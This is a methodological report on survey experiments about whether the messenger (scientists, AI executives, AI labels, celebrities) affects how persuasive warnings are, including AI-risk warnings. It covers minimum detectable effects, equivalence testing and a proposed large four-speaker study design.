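Brodeur and colleagues cite an experiment on home heating by Hafner, Elmes and Read (2019), *Exploring the role of messenger effects and feedback frames*. Households received messages from four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger did not matter for their heating choices, but the framing of the message had a substantial effect. Brodeur and colleagues give no effect sizes, so the messenger could still have had a small effect. The result transfers only partly to AI. People can check heating advice against their own bills, but nobody can check a prediction that AI will escape human control. People are also more likely to have strong feelings about Elon Musk than about someone giving heating advice.

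*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2025) tested warnings about false information on 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter. Everyone read eight posts, four of them false. In four of the five groups, the false posts carried a warning label, attributed in each group to a different source: the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four labels lowered trust in the false posts, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD. The largest difference between any two sources, the AI and the platform, was 0.12 SD, and it was no longer significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. The source might matter more here than in a full-length warning, because the labels contained no argument and gave participants little else to go on. But doubting a headline is a much smaller step than becoming worried about a catastrophe, and the AI label concerned other people's falsehoods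 rather than a danger from AI.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as salaries for college athletes. An AI model had written all the messages, but the team told some participants that the author was "an expert AI model", told others it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support was 1.0 point lower, or about 0.04 SD, when the label named the AI instead of the human expert, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.9 to 0.8. The team chose subjects on which few people have firm views, and AI risk is no longer such a subject. Each message also cited outside authorities and quoted a named expert, who may have impressed readers more than the label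 did. Neither of the supposed authors had anything to gain, unlike an AI executive.

These differences are much smaller than the 0.35 or 0.42 SD in the meta-analysis that *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites, but that meta-analysis included many sharper contrasts between speakers. A study of AI warnings should probably aim to detect about 0.1 SD, which is 2.5 points on a 100-point scale of concern if the SD is 25.

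### How small an effect the AI studies could find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find statistically significant in 80% of repetitions. For two groups of n people each, measured in SD, it is:

Minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / n)

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. In a two-sided 5% test, an estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all estimates would fall short. Increasing the true effect by another 0.84 standard errors raises the share of significant estimates to 80%.

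For a comparison of two speakers, Zhang's experiment on AI risks had about 106 people on each side. (The dataset's description doesn't give the exact group sizes, and unequal groups would make the study slightly less sensitive.) The minimum detectable effect is therefore:

2.80 × √(2 / 105.8) ≈ 0.385, or roughly 0.39 SD

The simplest correction for testing all 15 pairs of speakers divides the 5% threshold by 15, which replaces 1.96 with 2.94:

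(2.94 + 0.84) × √(2 / 105.8) ≈ 0.52 SD

To learn whether the gap between two speakers is larger for invisible risks than for visible ones, a researcher has to compare four groups of 53:

2.80 × √(4 / 52.9) ≈ 0.77 SD

The energy-use experiment was much larger. The warning about AI's electricity consumption reached 430 people in the scientist arm and 429 in the news arm:

2.80 × √(1/430 + 1/429) ≈ 0.19 SD

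| Comparison | People per group | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang: two speakers, both kinds of risk | about 106 | 0.39 SD |
| Zhang: the same, corrected for 15 pairs | about 106 | 0.52 SD |
| Zhang: two speakers, one kind of risk | about 53 | 0.54 SD |
| Zhang: interaction for one pair of speakers | about 53 | 0.77 SD |
| Energy use: scientist or news, warning only | 430 and 429 | 0.19 SD |
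| Energy use: scientist or news, both texts averaged | 861 and 856 | 0.14 SD |
| Energy use: interaction of speaker and text | 427 to 431 | 0.27 SD |

If two of Zhang's speakers truly differ by 0.1 SD, the study had only about an 11% chance of finding a significant difference, even without the correction. A significant result would also overstate the size of the difference, because only an estimate of at least 0.27 SD, nearly three times the true effect, can reach the threshold. So if Zhang's manuscript reports no significant speaker effects, small ones could still exist, and any significant effect it does report is probably larger than the real difference.

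In the energy-use experiment, opinions on regulating AI companies had an SD of about 50 points, so the limit of 0.19 SD is 9 or 10 points. The warning raised support for regulation by only 5.4 points, averaged over the two speakers. Support was 4.3 points higher when the warning came from the scientist than when it came from the news. If that is the true difference, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about 27% of the time.

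For beliefs about AI's effect on the environment, the standard deviation was about 60 points and the smallest detectable gap between speakers was about 11. This limit matters less here because the warning moved those beliefs by 29 points, so the study could have detected a large difference in persuasiveness between the speakers.

### When a null result is informative

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested on a non-significant result.

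An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Researchers first decide which effects are too small to care about, for example anything between −0.1 and +0.1 SD. Then they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect above the upper bound and one to rule out an effect below the lower bound. If both succeed, any remaining effect is probably negligible. The same decision can be read from a 90% confidence interval, which has to lie entirely between the bounds. (It is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at its own end.)

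A study can fail both to detect a difference and to rule one out. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an example in which two small groups do not differ significantly in heart rate (p = 0.28), but the data also cannot rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute, so the result is inconclusive.

Brodeur and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their published standard errors allow an approximate one. A natural first bound is 0.2 SD, the effect size they planned the study around. The gaps below are the scientist's result minus the news result for the warning about energy use.

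| Outcome | Gap in points | 90% confidence interval | Within ±0.2 SD? | Within ±0.1 SD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | 2.1 | −4.3 to 8.4 | Yes (±12) | No (±6) |
| AI's impact on humanity | 0.9 | −5.3 to 7.0 | Yes (±12) | No (±6) |
| Stricter regulation of AI companies | 4.3 | −0.9 to 9.6 | Barely (±10) | No (±5) |

The first row supports the researchers' conclusion that the speaker had minimal impact. The gap between speakers is probably at most 8 points, compared with a message effect of 29. In the third row, the test succeeds only because the bound is so wide. It would be odd to call a speaker effect of 9 points on regulation negligible when it would be larger than the effect of the whole warning.

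The study was not large enough to reliably rule out effects beyond 0.1 SD. According to Lakens's table of sample sizes, an equivalence test needs 1,713 people per group to have an 80% chance of doing so if the true effect is zero. For effects beyond 0.2 SD, it needs 429 per group.

Gallegos and colleagues have a more convincing null result. The 90% interval for the effect of their AI label runs from about −2.6 to 0.5 points, which is within the 3 points in either direction that they had planned to detect. But they had not registered 3 points as an equivalence bound. Researchers should publish their bounds in advance, because after seeing the data it is tempting to pick ones that the result will satisfy.

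### Speakers that nobody notices

When some participants don't notice who gave the warning, the measured effect of the speaker shrinks. If a scientist's name raises concern by 0.2 SD among people who notice it, but only 60% do, the average effect is 0.12 SD. Detecting that takes 2.8 times as many participants as detecting an effect of 0.2 SD.

About 90% of the people in Horne's labelled groups remembered seeing warning labels. They were asked whether they had seen labels and on which headlines, but not who had issued them. The energy-use survey did ask about the source, but it offered three possible answers, so a third of the people who didn't know would have guessed correctly. If 80% had chosen the right answer, only about 70% would have known it. Brodeur and colleagues did not report the answers, but they could still use them to make this correction.

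The remedy is to make the speaker's identity hard to miss. Gallegos and colleagues had participants pick one of ten numbered experts or AI models whose perspective they would supposedly read. Afterwards, 95% of the AI group and 89% of the human group believed the label.

Dropping everyone who fails the check can bias the comparison. When Gallegos and colleagues did so in an additional analysis, the AI label's disadvantage grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points (p = 0.063). People who suspected that a text labeled as human-written came from an AI may also have found it less persuasive, in which case removing them would make the human label look more persuasive than it was. It is safer to keep everyone and divide the average effect by the share who noticed the speaker, though this assumes that the name had no effect on the rest.

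### Famous names and true attributions

An unnamed "scientist" and Geoffrey Hinton are very different speakers. The largest experiment in this report that used famous names is about the COVID-19 pandemic. Abu-Akel, Spitz and West (2021), in *The effect of spokesperson attribution on public health message sharing*, showed 12,194 people in six countries a call for social distancing. The call either named no supporter or named one of four: the immunologist Anthony Fauci, a senior government politician, the actor Tom Hanks or the media personality Kim Kardashian. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to share the message.

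Fauci's message was rated 1.85 points higher than Kardashian's but only 0.28 points higher than the message with no name, so most of the gap came from Kardashian's name, which lowered the rating by 1.57 points. Abu-Akel and colleagues put the gap between Fauci and Kardashian at 0.45 SD, which is too low by the usual definition. The SD on a scale from 1 to 7 cannot exceed 3, so 1.85 points is at least 0.6 SD, about five times the largest gap between speakers in Horne's study. Part of the gap may reflect willingness to share rather than persuasion, since someone can agree with Kardashian about social distancing and still not want to post Kardashian's picture.

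Famous people differ from one another in many ways, which makes their effects hard to explain. Abu-Akel and colleagues note that they can't tell whether Fauci did well because of his expertise, age or frequent television appearances. The politician representing "the government" also varied by country. The government scored 5.3 in Brazil, where the named politician was the health minister, and 2.9 in Spain, where it was the prime minister. To support conclusions about scientists in general, a study should use several scientists and also include a version with a generic label.

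The pandemic experiment also avoided false attributions. The team checked that each named speaker had publicly supported social distancing, and when it found no such statement from Brazil's president, it used the health minister. Gallegos and colleagues, in contrast, told some participants that a human had written an AI's text, and corrected this at the end. That seems harmless when the text is about college sports. An invented government warning that AI may kill millions is riskier, because people who leave the survey early never see the correction, and participants can share screenshots without it. Researchers can avoid this by asking real people to endorse the text before the study starts.

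### One reading, a paid panel and no consequences

The experiments on AI risks measured attitudes right after a single message, when participants are most likely to remember the speaker. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people found product claims less credible when they were labeled "advertisement" than when they were attributed to a trustworthy source, but this difference was much smaller in a later test. Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* reviews studies in which a message became more persuasive over time even though people had at first discounted the speaker. This happened when both the arguments and the reason for discounting them had made a strong first impression.

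An AI executive whom participants dismiss today might therefore be about as persuasive as a scientist a month later, once people remember the argument better than who made it. To test this, researchers would need to contact the same people again after a few weeks and ask how concerned they are about AI risk, without mentioning the speaker. A single follow-up wouldn't show the effect of hearing the same executive repeat the warning every month.

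The control group in the energy-use experiment reported working on the online panel Prolific for an average of 13 hours a week. People with that much practice know that a survey may test whether they have read the text, so they probably read it more closely than they would read the news. The studies' online panels also leaned left. Horne's sample was 54% liberal and 20% conservative, and Gallegos and colleagues' sample was 49% Democrats and 20% Republicans.

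This imbalance matters if the speaker effect depends on party. For example, if a scientist raised concern by 4 points more than an executive among Democrats and by 2 points less among Republicans, the average difference would be 1 point in a sample with equal numbers of each, but 2.3 points in a sample with 49 Democrats for every 20 Republicans. Researchers can set quotas for each party and report the results separately, or recruit from a panel that selects people at random from the whole population. Using such a panel costs more but also reaches people who would never sign up for paid surveys.

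Finally, participants can tell a researcher that they support a policy without having to act on it. A stricter test would let them send a letter to their member of Congress or give part of their payment to a campaign. But few people will do either, and differences between small percentages are hard to detect. If 5% send the letter after an executive's warning and 6% after a scientist's, a study needs more than 8,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

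### Too little room for concern to rise

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, including 38% who were "very concerned". That was the highest answer available, so no warning could have raised the answers of those 38%.

Suppose a scientist's name makes one in five people one step more concerned on Quinnipiac's four-step scale. If everyone had room to move, the average would rise by 0.2 steps. With 38% already at the top, it rises by less:

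0.62 × 0.2 = 0.12 steps

If answers are equally spread out in both cases, detecting the smaller rise takes 1 / 0.62², or 2.6 times as many participants. A study that doesn't allow for this could report that scientists and executives are equally persuasive when answers were just too close to the top of the scale to show a difference. Horne had the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Even without a label, participants were so reluctant to share false posts that the warnings could hardly increase their reluctance.

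Policy questions can leave even less room. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. But only 30% chose the most drastic of four options, to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. Imagine that a speaker wins over one in ten of the people who don't yet hold each view:

| Policy | Support before | Support after | People needed per group |
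|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | 86% | 87.4% | about 9,200 |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | 37% | about 710 |

Researchers who ask about the popular policy need 13 times as many participants to detect the same success rate. The true ratio is probably even higher, because the few remaining opponents of safety standards are probably harder to persuade than the average person. It is better to ask about policies that divide the public, and to measure concern on a scale from 0 to 100 or as an estimated probability of catastrophe.

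People may be so worried because they have already heard the warnings, a problem that a finer scale doesn't solve. If participants have already heard Amodei's warning, reading it again may add little, and executives will look like weak speakers even if they caused much of the original concern. Researchers should at least ask people beforehand which warnings they remember and from whom.

The poll also shows why a warning text should describe one specific danger. In it, 52% of Americans said they were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. A speaker who is convincing about one of these dangers may not be convincing about the other.

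### A test with four speakers

A catastrophe experiment could use a text of about 150 words warning that AI agents might escape human control and kill a large number of people. Before the study, the researchers would ask three AI scientists, three AI company executives, three government officials and three leaders of advocacy groups, all well known, to endorse the exact text. If no executive agreed, the researchers would have to soften the text for everyone. If they softened it only for executives, they would again be unable to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the wording.

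Each participant in the four speaker arms would see one endorser's name, job and photograph above the warning. A fifth arm would read the warning without a name, to show whether each speaker strengthens or weakens its effect. A sixth arm, the control group, would read an unrelated text.

The sample size follows from the formula for the minimum detectable effect, solved for n. To detect a difference of 0.1 SD between two speakers:

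n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people per arm

Four speakers make six pairs. Dividing the 5% threshold by six replaces 1.96 with 2.64:

n = 2 × (2.64 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 2,422 people per arm

Measuring concern before the warning as well as after it reduces the number of participants a study needs. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the study needs (1 − r²) times as many participants as it would with only the later measurement. Gallegos and colleagues could detect a difference of about 0.1 SD with only some 530 people per group, because earlier support and the choice of policy explained 68% of the variation in later support. But they asked the same question twice in one session and reminded participants of their first answer, which may have discouraged people from changing it. It would be better to ask the first question a week earlier and give no reminder. The correlation might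 then be about 0.7, so the study would need 51% as many participants.

That first survey would also measure participants' trust in all four kinds of speaker, to test whether trust changes a speaker's effect. The researchers would ask about concern again four weeks after the warning. The last row of the table assumes that 30% of participants have dropped out by then and that the correlation is still 0.7.

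| What the study should achieve | People per arm | Four speaker arms | All six arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 0.1 SD between two speakers chosen in advance | 1,570 | 6,280 | 9,420 |
| The same for all six pairs of speakers | 2,422 | 9,688 | 14,532 |
| The same, with concern measured a week earlier | 1,236 | 4,944 | 7,416 |
| The same, four weeks after the warning | 1,766 | 7,064 | 10,596 |

The full design therefore needs about 10,600 people, which is about five times as many as the energy-use experiment had and fewer than Abu-Akel and colleagues recruited in one week. People who drop out before the warning only raise the cost, because the computer has not yet assigned them a speaker. Dropouts after the warning are more serious, because one speaker might drive away people who would have stayed for another, so the researchers should compare dropout rates between arms.

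After reading the text, participants would rate their concern from 0 to 100 and say whether they want to stop the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. They would also decide whether to send a letter to Congress, though even this study is too small to detect a one-percentage-point difference in the share who do. The question about who endorsed the text would come last so that it couldn't draw attention to the speaker before participants gave their main answers.

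The researchers would register bounds of ±0.1 SD for an equivalence test. If two speakers are equally persuasive, the study would have about a 93% chance of showing that their effects differ by less than 0.1 SD, even four weeks later. These numbers apply to the 12 speakers in the study. If Hinton and Bengio have very different effects, adding participants would not show how persuasive scientists are in general, and the researchers would have to recruit more scientists as speakers.
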